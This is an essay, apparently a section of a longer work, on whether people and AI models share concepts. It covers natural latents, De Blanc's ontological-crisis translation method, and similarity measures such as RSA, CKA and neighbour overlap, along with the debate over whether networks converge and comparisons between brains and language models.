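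Quine compared speakers of a language to bushes trimmed to the same outward shape, with very different twigs and branches inside. He did not see these inner differences as a problem for everyday conversation, because people can communicate when their outward use of language matches.

In *Natural Latents*, John Wentworth and David Lorell start from the same problem but think people's concepts match better than the example of the bushes suggests. Babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples. Wentworth and Lorell infer that babies must have ruled out nearly all the possible meanings before they heard the word. If so, something must make some latent variables much more likely than others to be what a word means.

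### Two stickers on a kettle

The problem already arises with two observables. Suppose a kettle has two heat-sensitive stickers, each either red or green. Alice and Bob have watched the stickers for years and agree on the probabilities: 45% for two reds, 45% for two greens, and 5% for each of the two mixed pairs.

Alice believes that the kettle is either hot or cool, with equal probability, and that each sticker independently gets this wrong with probability e. The stickers match when both are right or both are wrong, so

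(1 − e)² + e² = 0.9

and e is about 0.053.

Bob has no notion of heat. He believes that the first sticker is red or green with equal probability, and that the second copies it nine times out of ten. His latent variable is simply the colour of the first sticker. (It is odd to call something visible a latent variable, but it does the same job in his model, because it explains why the two colours go together.)

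Their predictions are identical, but their latent variables are not intertranslatable. If Bob tells Alice that his is red, she can conclude only that the kettle is hot with a probability of about 0.947. Her remaining uncertainty, measured as entropy, is

−0.053 log₂ 0.053 − 0.947 log₂ 0.947 ≈ 0.30 bits

where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. She had 1 bit to begin with, so Bob's report helps a good deal, but no translation rule could remove the rest. Bob would be equally uncertain about his variable if Alice told him hers.

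As with the steam and the pain, an intervention could distinguish the two models. If a child paints the first sticker green, Bob will expect the second to turn green too if he takes his model to describe causes, but Alice won't. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the same point about the representations that networks learn. No intervention could distinguish Poincaré's two theories, though, because they also predict the same experimental results.

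### When Alice can count on a translation

Wentworth and Lorell ask what Alice's latent variable would have to be like for her to be sure of recovering it from Bob's, without knowing how Bob thinks. They assume that the two agree on the probabilities of some observables, which fall into at least two parts, X₁ and X₂. The two may disagree about anything else. They also assume that each person's latent variable, Λ, fully explains why the parts go together:

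p(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = p(X₁ | Λ) p(X₂ | Λ)

This condition is called mediation. Alice's and Bob's variables both satisfy it. Alice's does because once she knows that the kettle is hot, the first sticker gives her no more information about the second.

Their other condition is redundancy. A variable is redundant if someone could work it out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. In a photograph of a bicycle, many small patches each reveal the bicycle's colour. But the colour may not explain everything the patches have in common, such as the lighting, so it can be redundant without being a mediator.

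A natural latent is both redundant and a mediator. The temperature of a gas in a box closely approximates one. It is redundant because we would measure almost the same temperature in any reasonably large portion of the gas. It is a mediator because, once we know the temperature, knowing the detailed motions in one portion barely helps us predict the motions in a distant portion.

The central theorem is that a mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose Bob's variable is a mediator and Alice's is redundant. Once Bob's variable is fixed, the two parts are independent of each other. But Alice's variable can be read from either part, and the two readings must always match. Two independent quantities can always match only if neither varies, so fixing Bob's variable also fixes Alice's. Her variable is therefore a function of his.

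If Alice's latent is natural, she can therefore recover it from Bob's, whatever mediator he uses. Bob's latent may contain more than hers. For example, he might track a gas's temperature along with many irrelevant details. If his latent is also natural, each determines the other, as Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures do.

The converse also holds. Bob can use X₁ as his latent variable, as he did with the first sticker, because X₁ can't vary with anything once he knows it, or he can use X₂. To be sure of recovering her latent in both cases, Alice must be able to work it out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is what redundancy requires. So she is guaranteed to recover her latent from any latent Bob could use if and only if hers is natural. In the sticker example it isn't, because one sticker leaves her 0.30 bits short of determining it.

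Heat becomes safer to talk about as the world contains more records of it, so more stickers would help. Suppose each side of the kettle has three, all as unreliable as before. Someone who can see only one side now has an average uncertainty of about 0.05 bits about whether the kettle is hot. In the approximate version of the theorem, if each part leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable, then any exact mediator leaves at most 2ε. So any variable Bob uses that fully explains why the two sides go together will leave Alice with at most about 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the heat.

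### A coin that two people describe differently

Wentworth and Lorell give an example in which the two variables differ in detail. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median result, which is the side that came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches. The majority side is almost redundant, because the second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first. The exceptions come from nearly fair coins. A thousand flips determine the bias to within roughly 0.03, so the majority is in doubt only for biases between about 0.47 and 0.53, which make up about 6% of the range. For each of these coins, heads and tails are about equally likely to be the majority, so the uncertainty is about 1 bit. The average uncertainty should therefore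 be about 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058.

By the theorem, someone who knows the coin's bias has at most twice that much uncertainty about the majority in the first batch, or about 0.12 bits. (A more careful version of the proof brings this down to 0.058, because the first batch settles its own majority exactly.)

Someone who thinks in exact biases can nearly always understand someone who thinks only in terms of "mostly heads" and "mostly tails", but not the other way round. If Carol tells a friend that heads came up more often, the friend can't tell whether the bias is 0.6 or 0.9.

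Johannesson points out that Quine's own test for whether two theories are the same can also give different results depending on which theory is reinterpreted. For example, suppose one theory claims only that everything is warm, and another has no special vocabulary and makes no claims. If we reinterpret "is warm" as "is identical with itself", the first theory becomes a truism that the second already implies. But the second has no words that we could reinterpret to produce the first.

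### What the guarantee leaves out

Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one requires that some feature of X₁ always equal some feature of X₂, and that the two parts have nothing else in common. Our original two stickers don't have one, because every combination of colours sometimes occurs. Wentworth and Lorell say that the interesting cases are usually approximate. Under the natural abstraction hypothesis, many everyday human concepts are approximate natural latents. The heat of a kettle probably qualifies, since it affects the steam, the steel, the water and anyone who touches them. A grudge that someone has never acted on leaves hardly any evidence, so another mind's model is not guaranteed to contain it.

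The woman and the chatbot also share few observables. The theorem allows for this, because the parties need to agree only about some observables, and these could be words. For example, X₁ and X₂ could be the two halves of a long conversation about a kettle. A reader could probably work out from either half how hot the kettle was, so its temperature is a reasonable candidate for a natural latent over the text. But the guarantee would then cover only what someone can recover from text, not how the metal will feel.

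The theorem assumes that a person and a language model assign exactly the same probabilities, which they never do, even over words. However, an appendix to *Natural Latents* proves that if one distribution has a given structure and another is close to it, the second nearly has that structure too. This suggests that small disagreements about words would weaken the guarantee only a little. The theorem also assumes that the language model has a latent variable that explains how the parts of a text go together. This assumption is more awkward, because someone would first have to decide which of the model's activations count as this variable.

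Quine's rabbit problem also remains. A rabbit and its attached parts are always present together, so probability treats their presence as the same variable. Two agents could share a natural latent perfectly while the linguist still couldn't tell which of the two their word referred to. The theorem therefore answers the worry that people with matching predictions might have mismatched latent variables, at least for natural latents, but it doesn't settle what those variables represent. This hardly matters in the kitchen, where confusing a kettle with its attached parts has no practical consequences. It would matter if two things a word might refer to usually occurred together, but not always.

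Agents may not know how to find a translation even when one is guaranteed to exist. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents who want to communicate could look for parts of the world that have natural latents and use words for those latents. The agents would still have to work out which word went with which latent, and the rule that connects Bob's variable to Alice's might be extremely complicated.

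### Building a translation

In an earlier paper, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) tried to construct a translation directly, for a single agent that changes its mind about what the world contains. If programmers define the agent's goal using its first model, or ontology, the goal may no longer make sense once the agent adopts a better one. For example, a machine might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it then learns quantum mechanics, its new model may not refer to atoms at all. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

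His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. The agent acts, the hidden state changes, and the agent receives a sensor reading. He looks for two maps, φ from the new model's states to the old model's, and ψ from the old back to the new. Either map can be uncertain, so that it sends one state to several others with different probabilities. Write T for the table of probabilities that an action will lead from each state to each other state, and A for the table of probabilities of each sensor reading in each state. He wants

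T_new ≈ ψ T_old φ

A_new ≈ A_old φ

The first line, read from right to left, translates a state from the new model into the old one, uses the old model to predict what the action will do, and translates the prediction back. The result should be close to the new model's own prediction. The second line requires the old model, after translation, to predict the same sensor readings as the new one. Both conditions should also hold in the opposite direction. A simple search then adjusts φ and ψ to reduce the total mismatch.

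De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. The agent can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, but it then discovers that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten searches, φ matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the second square with the second, and the fourth with the third. It split the middle square almost evenly between the old corridor's two interior squares. The agent's goal therefore carried over to the right end of the longer corridor, where most people would expect it.

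Going from the new model to the old one and back lost some information. Both ends returned to themselves almost every time, but the middle square, which has no state in the four-square model, did so only about 28% of the time. This loss did no harm because the goal depended only on the right end.

De Blanc's method produces a translation but does not guarantee a good one. The search sometimes settled on worse answers, and he describes the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models. It also assumes that both models have the same sensors and possible actions. He leaves it to others to solve the case where these differ, as they do for a person and a chatbot.

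### Models that nearly agree

Two language models that predict exactly alike are guaranteed to have a linear translation between them. Nielsen and colleagues prove, with a counterexample, that this guarantee does not hold when the predictions are only close.

The models they study turn a context x, such as the beginning of a sentence, into a list of numbers f(x), and have another list g(y) for each possible next word y. The probability of a word is

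p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y))

We can picture each list as an arrow. A word is likely when its arrow points in much the same direction as the context's arrow, and longer arrows strengthen this effect.

Nielsen and colleagues take one such model and build a second by shuffling which word has which arrow. They move each context's arrow to keep it at the same angle to the arrow of its most likely word. The shuffle changes the layout, so words that were neighbours may now be far apart. They then lengthen all the word arrows in both models. In each context, both models put more and more probability on the most likely word, and since that word is the same in both, their predictions converge. As the word arrows grew from length 3 to 18, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how much two distributions differ, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The similarity of the two layouts stayed at about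 0.001 or less, on a scale where 1 means that a linear translation fits perfectly.

The standard measure misses the difference because it gives very little weight to unlikely words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models are given "The kettle is still" and both assign "hot" a probability of 0.998. The first assigns 0.0019 to "warm" and 0.0001 to "purple", while the second swaps these two values. The divergence between the models is less than 0.01 bits, although the second gives "purple" nineteen times the probability of "warm".

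They also define a stricter distance, which compares the logarithms of the probabilities and so gives more weight to differences on unlikely words. If two models are within ε of each other by this measure, and their representations have M dimensions, the dissimilarity between those representations is at most 2Mε. Dissimilarity never exceeds 1 on their scale, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M). For a language model with 1,000 dimensions, ε must be below 0.0005, which would be hard for a person and a machine to achieve.

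Classifiers can also develop different layouts without any deliberate shuffling. Nielsen and colleagues trained the same kind of image classifier more than once on photographs in ten categories. The cluster of trucks lay between the cars and the ships in one classifier, and between the cars and the horses in another. The two performed almost equally well, but their predictions were not especially close, so this shows only that equal performance is compatible with different layouts. On artificial data, wider networks made more similar predictions and had more similar representations, which gives some support to the idea that larger networks converge.

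Translation between two classifiers can still be possible when they arrange their clusters differently. Both have a cluster for trucks, and a short table could match up the clusters. The classifiers share a latent variable, roughly the kind of object in the photograph, but differ in similarity structure. This difference is harmless for sorting photographs, but it could mislead someone who used the layout of the clusters to guess how a network would treat an unfamiliar vehicle.

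### One skull, two networks

The guarantee about linear translation covers only a network's last step, which selects a word or label. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) examined every layer of two networks that produced the same output for every possible input.

Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so running it on every position produces a picture that is a complete record of its behaviour. Both networks produce a skull, and the two skulls look identical. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing parents for each generation from 15 candidates. Kumar and colleagues gave the second network the same layout of neurons, started it with random weights and trained it by the conventional method to copy the first network's skull.

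Each neuron also responds to every position, so the researchers could draw its activity as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and different neurons handle features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, most of the pictures are a disorderly patchwork, and symmetry appears only in the final output. When Kumar and colleagues varied individual weights, the skull winked or its mouth changed height in the bred network, while the trained network produced meaningless distortions.

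They call the trained network's representation fractured, because it handles a single regularity in several disconnected places, and entangled, because features that should be independent interfere with each other. They also considered whether they were just looking at tidy features from the wrong angle, but this is unlikely because varying the weights in random directions gave the same contrast.

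A difference like this can stay hidden until something changes. A chatbot that had learnt separately that steel kettles, steel pans and steel radiators stay hot could answer every question about them as well as the woman does, so comparing their answers would not reveal the difference. If its developers then trained it on the properties of a new kind of steel, using only examples about kettles, it might go on giving the old advice about pans. She would expect the new properties to apply to both.

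There is little evidence that language models are like this. Kumar and colleagues give an example from GPT-3, released in 2020. It correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got the total wrong every time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They accept that such mistakes become subtler or disappear in larger models, but argue that the fractures could remain underneath. That is possible, since the skull network makes no mistakes at all, but it means that better answers can't be evidence against the hypothesis.

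Fracture may also be unusually likely in the skull example. The network was trained only to copy one picture, which put little pressure on it to represent the symmetry only once. A language model has to predict text about kettles, pans, radiators and much else, and on the convergence view, having many tasks rules out arbitrary solutions. Researchers have to examine a model's activations to find out how many are ruled out, because two models that give the same answers could still have different activations.

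## Whether overlap can be measured from the inside

A researcher comparing a person and a machine from the inside would ideally match the parts of one with the parts of the other, but nobody knows how to do this for a brain and a language model. A scanner records activity in thousands of small blocks of brain tissue, and a layer of a network produces thousands of numbers, but there is no list of which block goes with which number. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) avoids this problem by comparing the relations between items instead.

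Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a person and a machine represent a cup, a kettle, a lamp and a dog in similar ways. She records the pattern of activity that each item produces in both. For every pair of items, she calculates how much the two patterns differ, giving one table of distances for the person and another for the machine. (The person's ratings of how alike the items are can replace brain activity.) She then correlates the two tables, often using only the order of the distances. This comparison doesn't depend on how many neurons or network units there are, or on what any one of them does.

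Here are some invented results, ranked from the closest pair (1) to the most distant (6):

| Pair | Person | Machine | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup–kettle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| cup–lamp | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| cup–dog | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| kettle–lamp | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| kettle–dog | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| lamp–dog | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − (6 × 4) / (6 × (6² − 1)) = 1 − 24/210 ≈ 0.886

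where 1 would mean that the two orders are identical.

The researcher should check how likely a correlation this high is to arise by chance. Two of the 24 ways to pair the person's four items with the machine's four give a correlation of 0.886. One is the correct pairing. The other matches the person's cup with the machine's lamp, her kettle with its cup and her lamp with its kettle, so only the dog is matched correctly. A random pairing therefore has a probability of 2/24, or 0.083, of correlating this well, which is too high to rule out chance by the usual standard of 0.05.

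Someone who had only the two tables of distances couldn't tell which of the two pairings was right, because distances alone don't determine what any of the patterns refers to. If they guessed wrong, they might ask the machine for a kettle and get a cup. The researcher knows the correct pairing because she knows which item she was presenting when she recorded each pattern.

More items would make both problems less serious. There are over 3.6 million ways to pair ten items in one system with ten in another, and if the layout is irregular, very few of them will fit well. That is how Jha and colleagues could translate between text models without matched examples. But a ranking of kettles can match a ranking of mustards, so even when only one pairing fits, the two systems may not represent the same things.

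Two systems can also correlate highly while relying on different features. Suppose the researcher's photographs show kitchen objects on a white worktop and animals on grass. One system could sort them by object and the other by background, and the two tables would still look much the same. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that wrong inferences about mechanism could explain why comparisons between primate vision and neural networks have had contradictory results.

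### Whether similar meanings would be enough

Philosophers argued about such comparisons before neuroscientists adopted them. Paul Churchland proposed that a state's meaning depends on its position in the space of all the activity patterns a brain or network can produce, so two concepts are similar if they lie close together. This would be useful for a theory of communication. The woman and her grandmother have different beliefs about kettles, so if every belief affects what "kettle" means, they never mean exactly the same thing by it. On Churchland's proposal, they could still mean something similar.

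Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that this only moves the problem. We can compare the positions of the two women's concepts only if both are in the same space, and two spaces are the same only if they have the same dimensions. But we can't tell whether two dimensions are the same without knowing what each one means, and the proposal was supposed to work without relying on sameness of meaning. *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* (2024) points out that Fodor and Lepore were imagining dimensions that we could interpret one by one, such as blueness or height.

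*How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998) answered this objection by calculating the distances between points within each of two networks and then correlating the two lists of distances. Rotating a space or renaming its dimensions doesn't change the distances inside it, and the method can compare spaces with different numbers of dimensions.

Laakso and Cottrell tested the idea on small networks that learned to sort colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The networks received the samples in four encodings, which Laakso and Cottrell compared to the senses of different species. Three encodings represented measurements of the light from each sample, while the fourth just numbered the samples from 001 to 627. Networks with the same encoding but different random starting points had distances that correlated above 0.87. The correlations were still above 0.8 between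 networks with different encodings of the light, and somewhat lower when one network had only the numbers.

Some of this agreement was there from the start, because two of the light encodings had almost the same layout before any training. The numbered encoding is a better test, since it was almost uncorrelated with the others. But all the networks learned to give the same five labels, which pushes samples with the same label together and samples with different labels apart. The experiment shows that learners with different senses can arrive at similar layouts if they are taught the same labels. It didn't test learners that sort things for different purposes, as the woman and the chatbot might have learned to do.

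Laakso and Cottrell's measure answers the objection about dimensions, but it still relies on knowing in advance which point in one network corresponds to which point in the other. They labelled each point with the colour sample that had produced it, then matched the points that shared a label.

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, also argued that even if someone had a good measure of similarity, it couldn't replace sameness of meaning. A theory of meaning has to specify when a sentence is true. Being in a coma and close to death is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" isn't true of Nixon in a coma. A theory of meaning also has to explain what people do. If the woman wants to avoid touching hot metal and believes that the kettle is hot metal, we expect her to keep her hand away. If we know only that she wants to avoid something similar to what she believes the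 kettle is, we can't predict much. Their own example is imitation diamonds, which are made to be like diamonds, though Marilyn Monroe wouldn't have called them a girl's best friend.

Their underlying point is that similar things are always similar in some particular respect, and which respect can matter a great deal. A landscape with a tiger in it looks much like the same landscape without one, but the difference matters to anyone walking there. In the table above, the person and the machine disagree about whether a lamp is closer to a cup or to a kettle, and whether a dog is closer to a kettle or to a lamp. Both disagreements are harmless. If the table covered a thousand items and the two agreed about everything except which kettles were hot, the correlation would be nearly perfect, but the disagreement would be dangerous because someone could get burned.

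This is a convincing argument against using a similarity score to settle what a word is true of. It is a weaker argument against shared understanding, because two parties need to agree only in the respects that matter for what they are doing. But the researcher has to decide which respects those are before she measures anything, and she can't use an all-purpose score to make that decision.

### Distances and neighbours

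Researchers who compare networks often use two other scores. For centred kernel alignment, or CKA, they first subtract a system's average pattern of activity from its pattern for each item. They then make a table, K, of the inner products between the patterns for every two items, which are large when the patterns point in the same direction. If P is the person and M the machine,

CKA = Σ K_P(i, j) K_M(i, j) / √[Σ K_P(i, j)² × Σ K_M(i, j)²]

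where the sums run over all pairs of items i and j. The score is 1 if the two tables are proportional. Rotating one system's space or enlarging all of it equally makes no difference.

The other score is the nearest-neighbour overlap that Huh and colleagues used, which is the average share of an item's k nearest neighbours that two systems have in common. It does not depend on how far away those neighbours are. In the table of ranks, the person and the machine agree on the nearest neighbour of the cup and of the kettle but not of the lamp or the dog. The overlap with k = 1 is therefore 0.5, which is not far above the third expected by chance, even though the same data produced a high rank correlation.

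The two scores can disagree much more than this. Imagine three systems that each arrange the items along a line:

| System | Cup | Kettle | Lamp | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 100 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 1 | 100 |

A and B agree about every nearest neighbour and about the order of all six distances, but their CKA is only 0.86 because B puts the dog much further away than A does. B and C disagree about every nearest neighbour, yet their CKA is 0.999 because both put the dog far from everything else, which swamps their differences about the kitchen items. A person who wanted help making tea would be better off with a machine that matched her on nearest neighbours, since a high CKA would mostly show that the machine could distinguish kitchen items from dogs.

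### Whether networks grow more alike

On the convergence view, networks should resemble each other more as they become more capable. In 2026, several research groups disagreed about whether the evidence for this depends on the choice of score.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* identifies two reasons why larger networks could look more alike by chance. The first is width, because unrelated networks have a CKA above zero that rises with the number of directions in which their activity varies. If each network's activity varies evenly in 300 directions and researchers compare the two on 1,024 items, randomly mismatching the items still gives an average CKA of about 300/1,023, or 0.29. Chance overlap between lists of ten neighbours stays at about 0.01, however wide the networks are. The second is depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every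 layer of the other and report the best match. Going from ten layers to forty in each network raises the number of chances for a lucky match from 100 to 1,600.

The paper corrects for both by shuffling the items of one network many times and repeating the whole search for the best layers after each shuffle. This gives a threshold, τ, that shuffled items beat only about 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

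(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the original score doesn't exceed the threshold. If we applied the same method to the rank correlation between the person and the machine, using all 24 pairings, the threshold would be 0.886 and the calibrated score would be zero.

The paper then applies this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. The correction lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with vision networks from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. It concludes that as networks improve, they converge on which items are near each other, but not on the overall layout or even the distances between neighbours. The paper calls this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

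Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the calibration itself can remove a trend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small language model has a best CKA of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.10, while a larger one has a best CKA of 0.45 and a threshold of 0.25. Their calibrated scores are 0.33 and 0.27, so the larger model scores higher before calibration but lower after it. Shi and colleagues found that the threshold closely follows the highest chance score among the pairs of layers. That pair may not be the one with the best real match, so a larger model's calibrated score could fall because of a layer that contributed nothing to its best CKA.

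They tested this on four families of language models, using the rank correlation between a model's size and its CKA with vision networks, averaged over the vision networks:

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in the Pythia family, where the score rose faster with model size than the threshold did. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance instead of searching for the best one, the calibrated trend kept its original direction in all four families.

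Their own results are fragile too. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families each had only three sizes, too few to establish a trend. In the BLOOMZ family, preparing the activations differently reversed the trend at the middle layer for both neighbour overlap and CKA. They had also predicted that calibrating each pair of layers separately, before choosing the best, would preserve the LLaMA-1 trend, but it didn't. They conclude that convergence in the overall layout remains an open question, which seems right. Shuffling is a good test of whether two networks have anything in common beyond chance, but it is less suited to comparing how much different pairs have in common when their levels of chance agreement differ. The language models in this part of the dispute also date from 2023 or earlier, so the results may not apply to today's far more capable ones.

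Agreement about neighbours is better supported, but it also depends on the test. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) compared networks on much larger collections of pictures and captions. A larger collection can contain closer matches for each item. The nearest thing to a cup may be a kettle in a collection of four objects, but in a department store it will be one of several hundred other cups. With these closer matches available, a vision network and a language network often differ on which item is nearest.

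Shi and colleagues reproduced the fall by enlarging a collection from 256 images to 16,384. The typical overlap between vision and language networks, measured on ten neighbours, dropped from 0.091 to 0.0085. The researchers attribute at least part of the drop to the change of scale, because the overlap stayed nearly constant when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. Chance agreement also fell, from about 0.04 to 0.0006. The overlap was therefore roughly twice chance in the small collection and fourteen times chance in the large one, though the networks still rarely agreed on the finest distinctions.

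*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the contrast between local and global similarity is misleading, because neighbour overlap compares which items go together while CKA also compares how far apart they are. To compare which items go together across a whole layout, the paper uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. Agreement between the trees of vision and language networks grew with capability even after calibration, but it weakened when the lengths of the links also had to match.

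The tree is less global than it sounds, because it includes every item's link to its nearest neighbour. In the example with the cup and the kettle, the person's tree links cup to kettle, kettle to lamp and lamp to dog, and each link joins an item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links that vision and language networks shared were of this kind, so the tree mostly repeats the result about neighbours.

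They also asked whether distances in vision and language networks differ only because one network stretches the scale, as system B does with the dog. After a simple linear adjustment, allowing for any stretching that kept the distances in order explained almost none of the remaining difference. The networks therefore differ in which things they place further apart.

### What untrained networks share

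*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) presents evidence against taking a high CKA score as a sign of learning. Usama and Chang gave 800 questions on mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations to 14 language models and to untrained versions of the same models, with random connections. The average CKA between models was 0.864 for the untrained versions and 0.612 for the trained ones. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their common design, and that training makes them less similar.

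Chance agreement from width can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained networks also agreed more about nearest neighbours than the trained ones did, with an overlap of 0.592 compared with 0.435. A likelier explanation is that all the networks received the same questions. Untrained networks of similar design can each respond similarly to two questions that share most of their words, even though they haven't learned what the words mean. Training could then replace this shallow agreement with a smaller but more useful kind. The size of the drop is also uncertain. The same trained models have average CKAs between 0.83 and 0.90 elsewhere in the paper, so the figure seems to depend heavily on which layers and questions Usama and Chang included.

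Even so, a raw score of 0.6 or 0.8 means little unless it is compared with scores from untrained systems. The result doesn't settle the dispute about convergence, which is over whether networks become more similar as they become more capable, often when they learn from different kinds of data.

### Predicting one brain from a model or another brain

Comparisons with brains mostly use a different method, called an encoding model. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* reviews 25 brain-scanning studies from 2023 to 2025, and 22 of them used it. Researchers give a person and a language model the same story, allow for the few seconds by which blood flow lags behind brain activity, and fit a linear rule that predicts the scan from the model's activations. The brain score is usually the correlation between the predicted scan and the real one.

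The linear rule can use whatever helps and ignore the rest, so a high score doesn't mean that the brain and the model are organised alike. Suppose part of the woman's brain responds more strongly to rare words than to common ones. Activations that recorded only how rare each word was would predict that response well, even though they contained nothing about meaning. To deal with this, some researchers first predict the scan from simpler features, then test whether the language model can explain what those features leave unexplained.

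It is still unclear whether brain scores rise as models improve. According to the review, Antonello and colleagues found that scores rise steadily with the logarithm of model size. But larger models also produce longer lists of numbers, which give the linear rule more inputs. When Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, scored almost as well as models trained on billions. Language models improve a great deal between those two amounts of training, so the brain score must miss most of that improvement.

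According to the review, Merlin and Toneva still found a match between a language model's activations and the brain's language regions after controlling for individual words and for how well the model predicted the next one. The score therefore also reflects something else in the activations related to how people process language, though researchers can't yet say exactly what.

Other studies compare the brain activity of two people who are communicating, which allows researchers to check whether a closer match goes with better understanding. Stephens, Silbert and Hasson (2010), in *Speaker–Listener Neural Coupling Underlies Successful Communication*, scanned a woman as she told a story and then scanned people as they listened to the recording. Activity in the listeners' brains resembled activity in the speaker's, usually after a short delay, although in some regions the listeners' activity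 came first. The resemblance vanished when communication failed, for example when the story was in a language the listeners didn't know. The more a listener's brain activity anticipated the speaker's, the better the listener understood the story.

This fits Friston and Frith's claim that understanding involves generalised synchrony, because a listener can get ahead of a speaker only by predicting what she will say. But it doesn't show that the synchrony produces the understanding. Someone who follows a story well will anticipate what comes next and answer questions about it afterwards, whatever in her brain makes this possible.

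In *A Shared Model-Based Linguistic Space for Transmitting Our Thoughts from Brain to Brain in Natural Conversations*, Zada and colleagues (2024) used a language model to compare brain activity in speakers and listeners. They recorded five pairs of epilepsy patients, who had electrodes on the surface of their brains for medical reasons, while each pair talked freely. They then related the model's embedding of each word in context to the activity in both brains. The pattern associated with a word appeared in the speaker's brain before she said it and in the listener's soon after he heard it. The embeddings captured this match better than descriptions of the words' grammar or pronunciation did.

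A language model can therefore provide coordinates for some of what passes between two people. This overlap is significant, and it would be hard to explain if the model had learned nothing about how people use words in context. But the model in this study was only used to measure the conversation and took no part in it. Researchers could run a similar test on the woman and the chatbot by recording her brain activity and the chatbot's activations while the two discussed the kettle, then checking whether the match weakened when she misunderstood a reply. The match would still be easier to interpret on her side, because researchers could ask her afterwards what she thought the chatbot meant and compare her answer with what she did.

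### Whether both systems use what they share

All these measures record how two systems respond to a chosen set of items, and two systems that respond alike to those items may respond very differently to others. *Model Metamers Reveal Divergent Invariances Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Feather et al., 2023) describes a test that searches for such items. In the study of colour, metamers are lights that differ physically but look the same. The researchers made metamers for networks instead of people. They altered an artificial picture or sound until it produced nearly the same activity as a natural one at a chosen stage of a network, then asked people whether they could recognise it.

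When Feather and colleagues generated images to match a photograph's activity at an early stage of a network, people could often recognise what the images showed. When they matched a late stage, people often could not recognise the images at all. A network might treat a photograph of a kettle and a patch of what looks like coloured noise as the same thing, although no person would. Other networks also often failed to recognise these matched images, called metamers, which suggests that each network had learned to ignore somewhat different things. A network's scores on standard comparisons with the brain didn't predict how recognisable its metamers would be.

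The networks in this study processed images or sounds, so the result doesn't apply directly to a chatbot. The woman also won't often meet a picture that somebody has optimised to fool a network. Feather and colleagues found that some changes to a network's design or training made its metamers easier for people to recognise, so the mismatch isn't inevitable. But metamers show why agreement over ordinary photographs is incomplete evidence of overlap, since two systems can agree about every kettle in a collection and still differ considerably on what else they would classify as a kettle.

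A matching structure could also exist in both systems without playing the same role in each. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes, for example, a comparison between a language model's layout of colour words and a standard three-dimensional map of colours. Such a match shows that the model contains the information. To find out whether the model uses it when asked which paint would go with an orange kettle, researchers have to change the relevant activations and see whether the answer changes. Balcells and colleagues did this with belief states in strings of letters, and the models' predictions changed as expected.

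Usama and Chang tried to measure overlap using information that language models appear to share about whether their own answers are right. They trained a simple classifier on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer a question correctly, then applied it to another model. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 63% for always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the activity that the classifier relied on, only 1.5% of answers changed on the questions that every model had solved, and 5.5% on a larger set that most had solved. So the models may share this information but make little use of it. The evidence is thin, though, because the classifier was barely better than guessing, the set that every model had solved contained only five questions, and the method would miss information that the models store in a more complicated form.

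The same study found that models with similar activations can still give different answers. Pairs of models had a higher CKA on questions where they gave different answers (0.951) than on questions where they gave the same one (0.906). Their activations were also more alike on questions that most models got wrong than on ones that most got right, except in mathematics, where the pattern reversed. The similarity was much higher in the layers before an answer became readable from the models' activity (0.875) than in the later ones (0.274). Usama and Chang interpret this to mean that language models take in a question in similar ways and then do different things with it. The scores are uncalibrated, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution, but a gap as large as the one between earlier and later layers is unlikely to be an artefact of the score alone.

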